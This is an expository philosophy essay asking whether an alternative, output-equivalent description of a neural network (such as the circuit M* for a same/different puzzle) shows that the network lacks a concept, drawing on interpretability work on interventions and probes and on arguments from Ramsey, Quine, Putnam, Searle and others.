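# Does a behaviour-equivalent re-description of a neural network show that it lacks a concept?

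## The claim and what it assumes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which training tunes until the function gives good outputs for its inputs. Between input and output, it computes many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often claim that some of these numbers stand for a concept, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural or whether a product review is favourable.

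A common challenge to the claim that a network uses a concept is to re-describe how the network gets from input to output, in a way that predicts exactly the same outputs without mentioning the concept. Whether this shows that the network never used the concept depends on what is meant by "use", "description" and "the same network", each of which can mean quite different things.

### Hidden variables and interventions

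A network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, usually applies a simple non-linear function to it, and passes the result on. The results between input and output are the network's hidden variables, or activations. A hidden state is the list of all of one layer's activations on one input. Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), divides a network at such a layer into an upstream part, which turns the input into a hidden state, and a downstream part, which turns the hidden state into an output.

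An experimenter can read every one of these numbers, and can overwrite them too. An intervention sets a hidden variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network has two hidden units and computes logical AND on two inputs, each 0 or 1:

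- h1 = cos(20°)·x1 − sin(20°)·x2
- h2 = sin(20°)·x1 + cos(20°)·x2
- output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, where a positive output means "true"

On the input (0, 1) the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, which correctly means "false". Forcing h1 to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which flips the answer to "true".

The value 1.34 is arbitrary, and h1 never takes it on any of the four real inputs. An interchange intervention avoids this by using a value from another run. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, records the value of a hidden variable, and puts that value into the run on the original input, the base. The result is most informative when compared with the result of making the same swap in a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm stores the first input in a variable V1 and the second in V2, then combines them. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing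 the base's V1 with the source's makes the algorithm answer "true". In the network, h1 is 0.60 on the source, so the swapped run gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". Assuming h1 corresponds to V1, the network departs from the algorithm here even though it gets all four inputs right.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calculates this accuracy for another small network that is correct on all four pairs of truth values. With 16 ordered pairs of base and source and two variables to swap, there are 32 tests. The network fails six of them, so its accuracy is 81.25%.

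A low score may only mean that the experimenter swapped the wrong variables. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues rotate the pair (h1, h2) by −20°, the two new coordinates equal x1 and x2 exactly, and when these play the roles of V1 and V2, every swap gives the result the algorithm predicts. The rotation is a translation, meaning an invertible recoding of the hidden variables. An alignment map is a translation chosen, usually by training, to line up a hidden state with the variables of a proposed algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the algorithm and the matching interventions on the network have matching effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give the general theory behind these terms in *Causal Abstraction*.

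### Probes and linear features

A probe is a small model that researchers train on labelled hidden states to predict some property of the input. Unlike an intervention, it reads the network's state without changing it. Harding counts a probe as successful when its average error on new test inputs falls below a threshold. Success shows that the hidden state carries information about the property, but not whether anything later in the network depends on that information.

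The probe also has to be simple, or it may compute the concept itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that if the map from hidden state to concept is allowed to be extremely complex, finding one shows little more than that the input contained the information and the network did not destroy it. They therefore fix a class of simple maps in advance. Reading a single unit is about the simplest option, and it is sometimes enough. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found that one unit was a state-of-the-art predictor of sentiment. Most probing work allows any linear function.

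That choice rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features as directions or linear subspaces of their hidden state. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of units, so one feature may be spread over many units and one unit may take part in many features. If the hypothesis is right, rotations are the only recodings an interpreter needs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues worry that the hypothesis is too restrictive to build into a theory, and would use experiments to determine which recodings a network requires. There is at least one exception to the hypothesis among small recurrent networks, which process a sequence item by item. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that, in networks trained to repeat sequences, the direction of a vector stores which symbol occurred and its size stores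 the symbol's position. They knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

### What it takes to use a concept

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of hidden states represents a property:

- **Information:** the states carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a state can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

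Together they give "using a concept" a workable meaning. The middle one matters because a hidden state can carry information that the downstream computation ignores. The last is useful in practice because people who study language models want to explain failures as well as successes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation can be right only if the model has some state that stands for parts of speech and that state was wrong about this word.

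Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and philosophers disagree about the third, misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts close versions of information and use but drops misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. It also objects to Harding's tying representation to a task, which it considers harmless in work on particular applications but out of place in a general account. The tie is useful for a claim about re-descriptions, because whoever makes the claim must then state which inputs they have in mind.

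### Two circuits for one task

Geiger, Harding and Icard test these ideas on a puzzle that psychologists have long given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within each pair, same or different, is the same for both pairs. The answer is yes for two identical shapes beside two identical faces, and also for two different shapes beside two different faces. If each object is represented as a 0 or a 1, the input is four bits, A1 to A4.

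Their circuit M solves the puzzle in the obvious way. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and the output C is 1 if B1 equals B2. Each is 0 otherwise.

In M, the variable B2 meets all three of Harding's criteria for the concept "the second pair is the same". Its value matches that fact on every input, and C depends on it. It can also be wrong. If A3 and A4 are both 1 and someone forces B2 to 0, the rest of the circuit runs as though the pair differed and gives the wrong answer.

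The rival circuit, M\*, has the same inputs and the same output. Its variable D1 is 1 if the first pair is the same, just like B1. D2 takes all four inputs and computes the final answer directly, and C then copies D2. No variable in M\* belongs to the second pair. Only four cases need checking, since everything depends on which pairs match:

| First pair | Second pair | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 | C in both circuits |
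|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| different | different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuits give the same output on all sixteen possible inputs, so they are behaviourally equivalent. They are also related more closely, because one rule turns any state of M\* into a state of M. The rule leaves the inputs and C unchanged, sets B1 equal to D1, and sets B2 to 1 if D1 equals D2 and to 0 otherwise.

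On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the first pair is the same and the second is not, so M has B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0, while M\* has D1 = 1, D2 = 0 and C = 0. The rule correctly gives B1 = 1 and, since D1 and D2 differ, B2 = 0. This input is a slightly easy test, because D2 and B2 always agree when the first pair is the same. On 1, 0, 1, 0 they disagree, because D2 is 1 and B2 is 0. Since D1 is 0 and so differs from D2, the rule still gives the correct value, B2 = 0.

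The rule also works backwards. D1 equals B1, and D2 is 1 if B1 equals B2 and 0 otherwise. The four possible pairs of values for (D1, D2) map to four different pairs for (B1, B2), so the map loses no information and is a translation in the strict sense.

So M\* still contains information about the second pair. D2 agrees with B2 on exactly half of the sixteen inputs, and a probe that reads only D2 could do no better than guess. A probe that reads both D1 and D2 could recover B2 without error, but only if it is nonlinear, because no straight line separates the cases where two bits are equal from the cases where they differ.

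### The argument and its missing premise

Suppose that a network solves this puzzle, and that somebody who prefers M\* argues as follows:

1. M\* predicts every output of the network.
2. M\* has no variable for "the second pair is the same".
3. So the network does not use the concept "the second pair is the same".

The premises are about a description, but the conclusion is about a network. To connect them, the argument needs the premise that if a network uses a concept, every description that predicts all of its outputs has a variable for that concept. This makes the argument valid, but it is a strong premise because it covers every such description, however it was found. A weaker premise would be that only the best description needs a variable for the concept. The argument would then also need the premise that M\* is a better description than M, and a standard for "better". That standard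 might be fewer parts, a closer match to the network's machinery, or more success in predicting what the network will do on new inputs.

The stated premises also need clarifying. "No variable for the concept" can mean that no single variable takes the concept's value, or that the variables together do not determine it. Only the first is true of M\*. "Every output" means every output over some set of inputs. For the circuits, that set has sixteen inputs, which can all be checked, but for a language model any list of inputs is a small sample.

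Predicting every output includes predicting the mistakes, which creates a difficulty for Harding's third criterion. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that M describes almost perfectly, except that the network treats one pair of different objects as the same. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents that pair. But a rival algorithm could contain a variable like B2 with an exception for that pair, and it would fit the network perfectly. Under this more accurate description, the network makes no mistake. They conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on giving some descriptions priority over others, possibly over more accurate ones.

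### Three kinds of re-description

Premise 1 leaves open how the second description relates to the network, and there are three quite different ways for the outputs to match.

One way to re-describe a network is to translate it. The describer recodes the hidden variables with an invertible map and rewrites the mechanisms so that each converts the new variables back into the old ones, applies the old mechanism, and converts the result forward again. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues regard the two models as equivalent descriptions "of the same causal setup". Translation can hide a concept by making its value, which used to sit in one variable, depend on several. It can also reveal a concept. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that the search for circuit M in a network trained on the equality puzzle failed as long as the candidates were sets of individual units. After a learned rotation of a hidden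 layer, Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. How complex a translation may be is a separate question. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, with no limit on complexity, any algorithm can be made to fit any network that meets some minimal conditions.

Matching outputs can also come from a different mechanism. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a program that perfectly predicts the next tic-tac-toe board by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A table with sixteen rows would likewise match M and M\* on every input. It has no hidden variables, so no invertible map could turn its contents into B1 and B2. The concept is missing from the table because the table never computes it. To conclude that the network lacks the concept too, someone would have to show that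 the network works like the table.

M and M\* fall between these two cases. They are translations of each other on paper, but an engineer could build M as a chip with wires for B1 and B2, and M\* as a chip with wires for D1 and D2. The chips would react differently if someone forced a value onto a single wire. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that many people will feel strongly that M\* does not really implement M, and they attribute this feeling to intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

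The remaining possibility is a coarser or finer description of the same network. Geiger, Harding and Icard construct a network with four inputs, two rows of four hidden units and one output, of which M is a coarser description. In the first row, one unit computes A1 − A2 and its neighbour computes A2 − A1, with any negative result replaced by zero. Both units are zero if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive otherwise, so B1 records whether the two units have the same value. To get from this network to M, one ignores the second row of hidden units, merges the units of the first row into pairs, and merges the values each pair can take into two. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any alignment between a fine and a coarse model of this type breaks down into these three operations. The merging cannot be reversed, because B1 = 0 does not determine which unit was positive.

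A description can lose a concept by becoming less detailed or more detailed. Leaving out B1 and B2 as well gives a less detailed description that links the four inputs directly to C. It is correct on every input but has no variable for either pair. A full list of a network's weights and activations is more detailed and also predicts every output, but it rarely has an entry that corresponds to a concept people would name. Every trained network has such a list, so premises 1 and 2 are true of almost any network and almost any concept.

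## The view that a description without the concept counts against it

If every trained network has a description that leaves the concept out, finding one does little to show that a network lacks the concept. A serious version of the argument has to work out how the network stores information and show that nothing in it could be the concept. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued this way about beliefs, using two small networks as evidence.

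Ramsey and colleagues asked whether eliminativism might be true of beliefs. Eliminativism about some kind of thing is the claim that no such thing exists, and most people are eliminativists about witches. People once blamed witches for local calamities, then found better explanations and concluded that there were no witches. Ramsey and colleagues thought that if a certain kind of neural network turned out to be the right model of human memory, eliminativism about beliefs would be true as well.

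### Two networks and seventeen facts about animals

On their account, the common-sense view is that beliefs are separate states, each with its own meaning and effects. Someone can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. Inspector Clouseau may believe that the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed, and that the train he claims to have taken home no longer runs. Either belief is a good reason to think the butler is lying, and on the common-sense view there is a fact about which of them led Clouseau to that conclusion. Many older models of memory work the same way. In a semantic network, a diagram with a labelled node for each stored fact, a modeller can delete one fact without changing the others.

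Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Ramsey and colleagues trained it to classify sixteen propositions, ten true and six false. Eight input bits coded the animal and eight coded the feature, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions that were not in the training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

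Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of Network A that stored "Dogs have fur". Every answer depended on many weights and several hidden units, and each weight contributed to many propositions. In a semantic network, one can ask whether a particular stored fact contributed to a particular answer. They concluded that this question makes no sense for Network A.

They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and the differences did not line up with the extra fact. If networks stored facts separately, one might expect B to look like A with something added. On the common-sense view, everybody who believes that dogs have fur is alike in a way that supports predictions. Ramsey and colleagues also concluded from their comparison that the many possible networks that store this fact have nothing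 comparable in common that could be stated in terms of units and weights.

The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different random starting weights would probably also differ in many places. The paper reports no such control. Even renumbering the hidden units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. The lack of any obvious place for a single fact within Network A is stronger evidence.

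Ramsey and colleagues also make their conclusion depend on two conditions. If human memory works like Network A, and if the network is meant as a theory of psychology and not of the underlying hardware, then they conclude that there are no beliefs of the sort common sense describes. They do not argue that human memory works this way. According to the connectionism entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one common reply is that networks this simple cannot explain even short-term memory, so we can learn little about people from what they lack.

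### Can one memory act while its neighbours are idle?

Ramsey and colleagues considered that their networks might store facts separately, in a code nobody has spotted. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the system could erase only that sentence. They conceded they could not rule out such a code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to the critic to show that one was likely.

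That position was fairly easy to defend in 1990, but it is harder to defend now that researchers can search for hidden codes by training a translation, as Geiger and colleagues did with the equality puzzle. Ramsey and colleagues report inspecting weights and activations, but they report no interventions on them.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, answer the challenge with a concrete network as a counterexample. They say Ramsey and colleagues assume that if the units and weights encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded by the same units and weights must be active too.

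A network with two weights is enough to show that this assumption is not true in general. Let the output be w1·x1 + w2·x2, and suppose the network has to remember two things: the answer to the input (1, 1) is 3, and the answer to (1, −1) is 1. The weights (2, 1) give both answers, and both weights matter to both. But (2, 1) is also the sum of (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5):

| Part of the weights | Contribution on (1, 1) | Contribution on (1, −1) |
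|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Total: (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |

On the input (1, 1), the part of the weights that holds the other memory, (1, −1), contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Subtracting that part leaves the output for (1, 1) unchanged and turns the output for (1, −1) into 0, so the network loses only the memory of (1, −1). We can therefore tell which memory was active, even though the two memories share all their weights.

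The sum works out neatly because the two inputs are at right angles. Network A's inputs overlap heavily, since all the propositions about dogs share their first eight bits, and the network passes them through non-linear hidden units. So the example refutes the general assumption but doesn't show that Network A has separable memories. A full counterexample also needs memories that are both spread over shared weights and separable, because Ramsey and colleagues never denied that a network could give each fact its own units.

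Another reply is that the network's belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity across its hidden units when it receives that proposition. In Network A the pattern is (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even though they haven't thought about it today, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing the proposition about dogs.

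This is a good answer about beliefs, but it does not carry over to concepts. A network that uses the concept "the second pair is the same" needs a state for it only while working on the puzzle. Nicholas Shea (2007), as described in the same encyclopedia entry, proposes that the content of such states lies in how activation patterns cluster rather than in individual units. Clusters can be compared between networks with different architectures. Using such a measure, Laakso and Cottrell (2000) found that differently built networks trained on the same task developed strongly similar patterns. Networks may therefore have more in common than a comparison of their weights would suggest.

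### Parsimony

The example of the witches also suggests a simpler argument. If M\*, which lacks the variable for the second pair, predicts everything that M predicts, then the variable isn't needed to make those predictions, and a careful theorist should not believe in things that aren't needed.

M\* is simpler than M, though, only if one counts variables and ignores the size of the rules that connect them. Both circuits have two hidden variables, but nothing in M\* depends on D1, so one could delete it, leaving only D2. D2 must compute the answer from four bits in a single step, which takes a table of sixteen rows, plus two more for the output that copies it. M needs three tables of four rows each, twelve in all. The gap grows quickly with the number of possible objects. If each of the four positions could hold any of ten shapes, M would need 100 + 100 + 4 = 204 rows, and a direct table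 would need 10,000.

Even if the description without the concept is better, Ramsey and colleagues themselves point out that this is not enough to eliminate the concept. Copernicus's astronomy replaced Ptolemy's but kept the planets, and physicists kept temperature when they explained it as the average energy of moving molecules. They did abandon caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat. Something from the old theory survives if anything in the new one is similar enough to be identified with it. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding this and call it a judgement call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* contrasts light, which was identified with electromagnetic radiation, with demons, which have no counterpart in modern accounts of mental illness.

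By this test, the second pair is still present after the change from M to M\*, because D1 and D2 together still determine its value. That makes it much more like temperature than like a witch. It is really gone only in a lookup table for the puzzle.

The two descriptions may also not compete. Ramsey and colleagues assume that the network and the common-sense account are theories at the same level, so that if one is right the other must be wrong. But a re-description of a single network usually doesn't conflict with an account in terms of concepts, since the full list of weights and that account can both be true. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compares the case to quantum physics, whose failure to vindicate tables and chairs does not imply that there are none. Forster and Saidel likewise suggest treating networks and common-sense psychology as complementary.

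*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) discusses a more pointed example at length, Douglas Hofstadter's computer made of dominoes. The dominoes stand in branching and looping chains, and each one pops back up a fixed time after it falls, so the chains can carry signals and run a program that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone puts 641 dominoes in the input chain and pushes the first. A signal runs down one stretch of dominoes if the machine finds a divisor and down another if it finds none.

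An observer asks why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never falls when the input is 641. It stays up because its neighbours do, and the observer could trace this back through the whole machine. A complete account of this kind would predict the position of every domino at every moment without mentioning prime numbers. But the domino stays up because 641 is prime, and knowing this lets the observer predict that it will stay up for 643 and fall for 642 without tracing any chains.

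So a concept can be missing from a complete physical account and still explain what the system does. It is less clear that the machine itself has a state for primality. The prime stretch is a fair candidate if something further on depends on it, because a signal there carries the information that the number is prime and could be wrong if a domino jammed. But the chains that produce the signal test for divisors, and primality may be only the observer's way of summing up what they do. Gupta and Pruthi use the example to make a different point, that tracking a system's states is not the same as understanding it. They accept that one could add "641 is prime" to the list of states, but think a framework that allows such additions would explain less and be harder to falsify.

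### Asking for a part that does the work

Networks that perform well can be re-described even more generally. Training pushes a network towards the best predictions for its data, and statisticians can define these without mentioning concepts. If the penalty is the squared error, for example, the best prediction is the average value of the target given the input. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) began from the suspicion that networks might only estimate such quantities. He and his colleagues had argued in 2022 that networks represent only conditional probabilities.

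The suspicion is reasonable, because a network can give the right answers for reasons its users would not expect. Freiesleben mentions an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. It would have been wrong to infer from its accuracy that it used the concept of a husky. But the statistical description does not settle whether a network uses a concept, since it gives the outputs that a good network should produce and leaves open how the network produces them. A classifier that relied on the snow and one that relied on the animals' appearance could make the same predictions on photographs where every wolf stood in snow.

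Freiesleben therefore asks for evidence about the inside of the network. On his definition, a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

- **Coactivation:** the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or altering the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

In his example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve common addition problems it could solve before. These conditions resemble Harding's criteria of information and use, but omit the requirement that the state can be wrong.

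This test can support a sceptic's case. Freiesleben concludes that units which supposedly represent a concept often respond to it only weakly and do not play its functional role. This is evidence against the claim that a particular unit is the concept, and it comes from the network rather than from an alternative description of it. He thinks that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that humans do not have, but that the evidence is against networks storing them in single units.

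Whether circuit M\* has the concept "the second pair is the same" depends on what counts as a part, and Freiesleben allows a part to be a combination of several variables. Neither D1 nor D2 passes the coactivation test for this concept on its own. Together they pass it, and they also pass the functional test, because changing D2 while leaving D1 alone changes both the value they give for the second pair and the final answer. A sceptic who tests only single variables will report that M\* lacks the concept, so the two sides have to agree before the experiment on which combinations are allowed.

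### Addition by rules of thumb

Arithmetic in language models is a more promising example for the sceptic. Gupta and Pruthi cite Nikankin and colleagues (2024) among research suggesting that apparently tidy internal models are collections of learned heuristics. On this account, a model does arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, each useful for some inputs.

Suppose that a network adds 47 and 38 with two such rules. One uses only the final digits, 7 and 8, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The other estimates that the answer is within four of 86. The only number from 82 to 90 that ends in 5 is 85, so the network gives the correct answer. Neither rule is addition, and a description could list hundreds of such rules without using the word "addition".

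Whether this counts against the concept depends on which concept is meant. "Carrying the one" is a step in the method children learn at school. If experiments showed that rules like these two produced all the network's answers, and that no state kept track of a carried digit, then the network would not use carrying. The description in terms of heuristics would be good evidence of this because it would describe the network's own mechanism, unlike a list of rules invented to fit the outputs.

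"Addition" names what the whole procedure computes. Together, the rules might well pass Freiesleben's test for that concept, if they were active whenever the network added and the network could no longer add without them. They might also pass only in part, since Freiesleben points out that learning a concept comes in degrees. A child, for example, may be able to add positive numbers but fail when one of them is negative. He also reports Florian Boge's (2023) suggestion that networks develop proxies for concepts, which can replace a concept in some contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. A set of rules that works for two-digit numbers but fails for larger ones could naturally be described as such a proxy.

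### Unnecessary and unused

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the well-known example of a chess program that "wants" to get its queen out early. This description helps an opponent, who can plan to chase the queen around the board, but no state inside the program represents this aim. The aim emerges from many other things the program does. The example is a reply to anyone who, like Ramsey and colleagues, thinks the lack of a separate internal state refutes talk of beliefs and desires, since such talk may only describe a pattern in behaviour.

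The description remains useful, but it gives little support to the claim that a network uses a concept in the sense defined earlier, which requires an internal state. The sceptic is right about the mechanism here.

Ned Block (1981) described an extreme case of the gap between behaviour and mechanism, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything said so far. In principle, a big enough table could copy any behaviour over any fixed length of time. This is a reason to be wary of inferring a concept from good performance alone.

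As with the sixteen-row table for the puzzle, though, it does not follow that whatever the table copies lacks the concept. A table could also copy everything a person would say in an hour's conversation. If a copy without concepts showed that the original had none, people would have no concepts either. The table does show that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system has the concept or lacks it.

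A concept is unnecessary for predicting a network's outputs if some description predicts them all correctly without a variable for that concept. Nearly every concept is unnecessary by that standard. A network does not use a concept if none of its states carries information about it, or if the states that do carry it do not affect how the network performs its task. Suppose an engineer builds circuit M as a chip. M\* predicts every output of the chip, so the variable B2 is unnecessary for predicting them. But if the engineer fixes the wire for B2 at 1, the chip gives the wrong answer on all eight inputs in which the second pair differs.

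## The view that there is no fact about which description is right

Fixing the wire for B2 on the chip is an informative test only if that wire stands for "the second pair is the same". Some philosophers have argued that nothing settles what a word, a wire or a hidden variable stands for. If they are right, M and M\* are two ways of talking about a network, and it makes no sense to ask which describes it correctly.

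### Rival manuals and swapped words

W. V. Quine's version of the argument, in *Word and Object* (1960), is about translating human languages rather than recoding variables. Suppose speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. One translation manual translates this as "rabbit" and another as "undetached rabbit part". Pointing can't settle which is right, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. A linguist might point first at the ear and then at the tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speakers say yes, their answer seems to favour "rabbit", but the second manual can fit it equally well by translating their word for "is the same as" as "belongs to the same animal as".

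The second manual makes up for an odd translation of one word by adjusting the translation of another. Someone can re-describe a network in a similar way, by recoding a variable and then rewriting every mechanism that reads it. Quine held that rival manuals could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, and that even a complete physics would not settle which manual was right. This is stronger than the claim that linguists have too little evidence to identify the right manual, because Quine thought there was no fact about which one was right.

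Hilary Putnam reached a similar result in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) by changing what words refer to. Suppose the world contains only two objects, a cat called Tib and a cherry called Dot:

| Expression | Usual reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Tib" | the cat | the cherry |
| "Dot" | the cherry | the cat |
| "is furry" | the cat | the cherry |
| "is red" | the cherry | the cat |
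| "is heavier than" | cat to cherry | cherry to cat |

"Tib is furry" is true on the usual reading because "is furry" applies to the cat, and true on the swapped reading because "is furry" now applies to the cherry. "Tib is red" and "Dot is heavier than Tib" are false on both readings. No sentence in this small language changes its truth value, so we cannot tell from a list of all the true sentences which reading is correct. The same method works for any number of objects.

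One objection is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to say it. Putnam answered that we can reinterpret the word "causes" along with the others. David Lewis replied that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others and so make better meanings. According to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, Putnam meant the result as a reductio of metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the truth about the world is independent of how anyone describes or investigates it. He did not believe that what words refer to is really this unsettled.

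Swapping references changes what a variable is about but not the pattern of variables. After the swap there is still exactly one furry thing, and circuit M would still have a variable B2 with the same causes and effects. Showing that M lacks B2 requires an argument about which program a physical object runs.

### A program for a rock

Putnam gave such an argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), claiming that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. The programs are finite-state automata, which consist of a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction, which goes like this for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

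1. Divide the period into seven minutes.
2. For each minute, collect all the complete physical states that the rock passes through, down to the last detail. Call the collections s1 to s7. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings constantly alter the rock, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same state twice, and the collections don't overlap.
3. Choose a program. Putnam's alternates between two states, so its run is A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
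4. Define a new physical state, a, as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and another, b, as being in s2, s4 or s6.
5. Let a count as A and b count as B. The rock now goes through the program's states in the right order.

For a program that runs A, B, C, A, B, C, A, one only has to regroup the collections so that s1, s4 and s7 count as A, s2 and s5 as B, and s3 and s6 as C. The match comes entirely from how someone defines the states, and that person has to know the program's run in advance. Chalmers replies that a system really implements a program only if it would also have followed the program in circumstances that never arose.

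Searle (1990), *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, makes a similar claim but gives no construction for it. He says the wall behind him runs Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall has the same structure as the program. By his reasoning, a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs a program. His main argument was that being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property like mass. A heart pumps blood whatever anybody thinks, but a voltage is a 1 only because somebody treats it as one. On this view, even with a better definition of "running a program", there would still be no fact about which symbols an object contains.

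The rock is a poor model of a neural network, because nobody can give it an input and get a sensible output. Putnam recognised this and argued more narrowly that any object with a given input-output behaviour runs every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers illustrates how much this would allow with two machines, one that outputs 0 whatever number it receives and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If Putnam is right, the first machine also runs the second one's program, so it tests for primes.

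Chalmers found a gap in Putnam's proof but also showed how to fill it. On a standard definition, an object with the right behaviour runs every such automaton if it also records all its inputs and has a dial with enough spare settings. Adding an input record and such a dial could therefore make the machine that always outputs 0 count as a prime tester. This seems to me a reason to distrust the definition, and Chalmers himself goes on to require that a program's states correspond to separate parts of the machine. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about algorithms and networks is a modern result related to these.

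### One gate, two functions

An ordinary electronic gate is a better case for the view. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes one with two inputs and one output, each of which is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example around 1950.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
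|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The fourth column is the table for AND, and the last is the table for OR. Nothing about the gate makes one labelling more correct than the other. Each labelling is the same on every wire and works for every input, including those nobody tries. Unlike the labels given to the rock's states, these don't depend on knowing what will happen. Chalmers's reply to Putnam therefore doesn't apply to this example.

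Swapping the labels leaves some functions unchanged. A NOT gate turns high into low and low into high, so it is a NOT gate under either labelling. But such functions become rare as the number of inputs grows. The swap leaves four of the sixteen possible functions unchanged with two inputs, and 65,536 out of about 4.3 billion with five.

The problem also arises for devices that don't use zeros and ones. Fresco and colleagues imagine a box whose output voltage is the sum of its two input voltages, so that 1 volt and 2 volts give 3. The box adds if the voltages stand for the numbers 1, 2 and 3. But if each voltage stands for ten raised to that number, the inputs are 10 and 100, the output is 1,000, and the box multiplies.

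Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes one labelling correct. Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak appeal to meaning. Shagrir argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that laptops and nervous systems compute because they have certain semantic properties that stomachs and rocks lack. On such a view, the gate computes AND if its high voltage represents "true". This might well be right about computation, but it creates a problem for anyone trying to find out what a hidden variable means. Geiger, Harding and Icard take B2 to represent sameness because of its role in the computation. If we need to know what B2 represents before we can say what the computation is, that explanation is circular.

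Joe Dewhurst says instead that the voltages alone determine what the gate computes. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, while an AND gate and an OR gate with the same voltage table would compute the same function. They prefer to accept the indeterminacy, and suggest that brains may benefit from it by using one structure for several purposes.

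### If there is no fact

If there is no fact about which description of a neural network is right, a re-description cannot show that the network lacks a concept. The sceptic offers M\* as a replacement for M, but on this view M was never the uniquely true description, so finding another that fits equally well does not refute M. By the same reasoning, finding M in the network does not show that the concept is present, since M\* could also be found there. The most anyone could say is that the network uses the concept according to M and has no variable for it according to M\*.

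This view undermines the sceptic's claim that the network lacks a concept. It also gives no reason to rank networks below people, because Quine and Putnam were writing about human language. If their arguments show that no network has a definite concept of sameness, they show the same about the child who solves the puzzle.

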